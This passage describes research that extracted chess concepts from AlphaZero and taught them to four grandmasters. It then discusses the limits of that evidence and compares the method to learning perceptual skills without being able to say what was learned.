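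The researchers discarded most of the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose the stronger program's moves in new positions. To find concepts that human players might not have, they compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and kept the directions that AlphaZero's games represented better than the human games did.

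Four leading grandmasters then worked through the remaining concepts in three stages. They solved positions without help, studied positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and then solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

Four players and a small number of positions are not much evidence, and no comparison group spent the same time on ordinary puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of position the researchers chose, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to prefer unusual moves.

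Beginners in the chick-sexing lesson read a short description of what to look for, whereas the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, much as veterinary students learn to recognise a dull cow. A grandmaster could therefore have learned to find AlphaZero's move without being able to say what the concept was.
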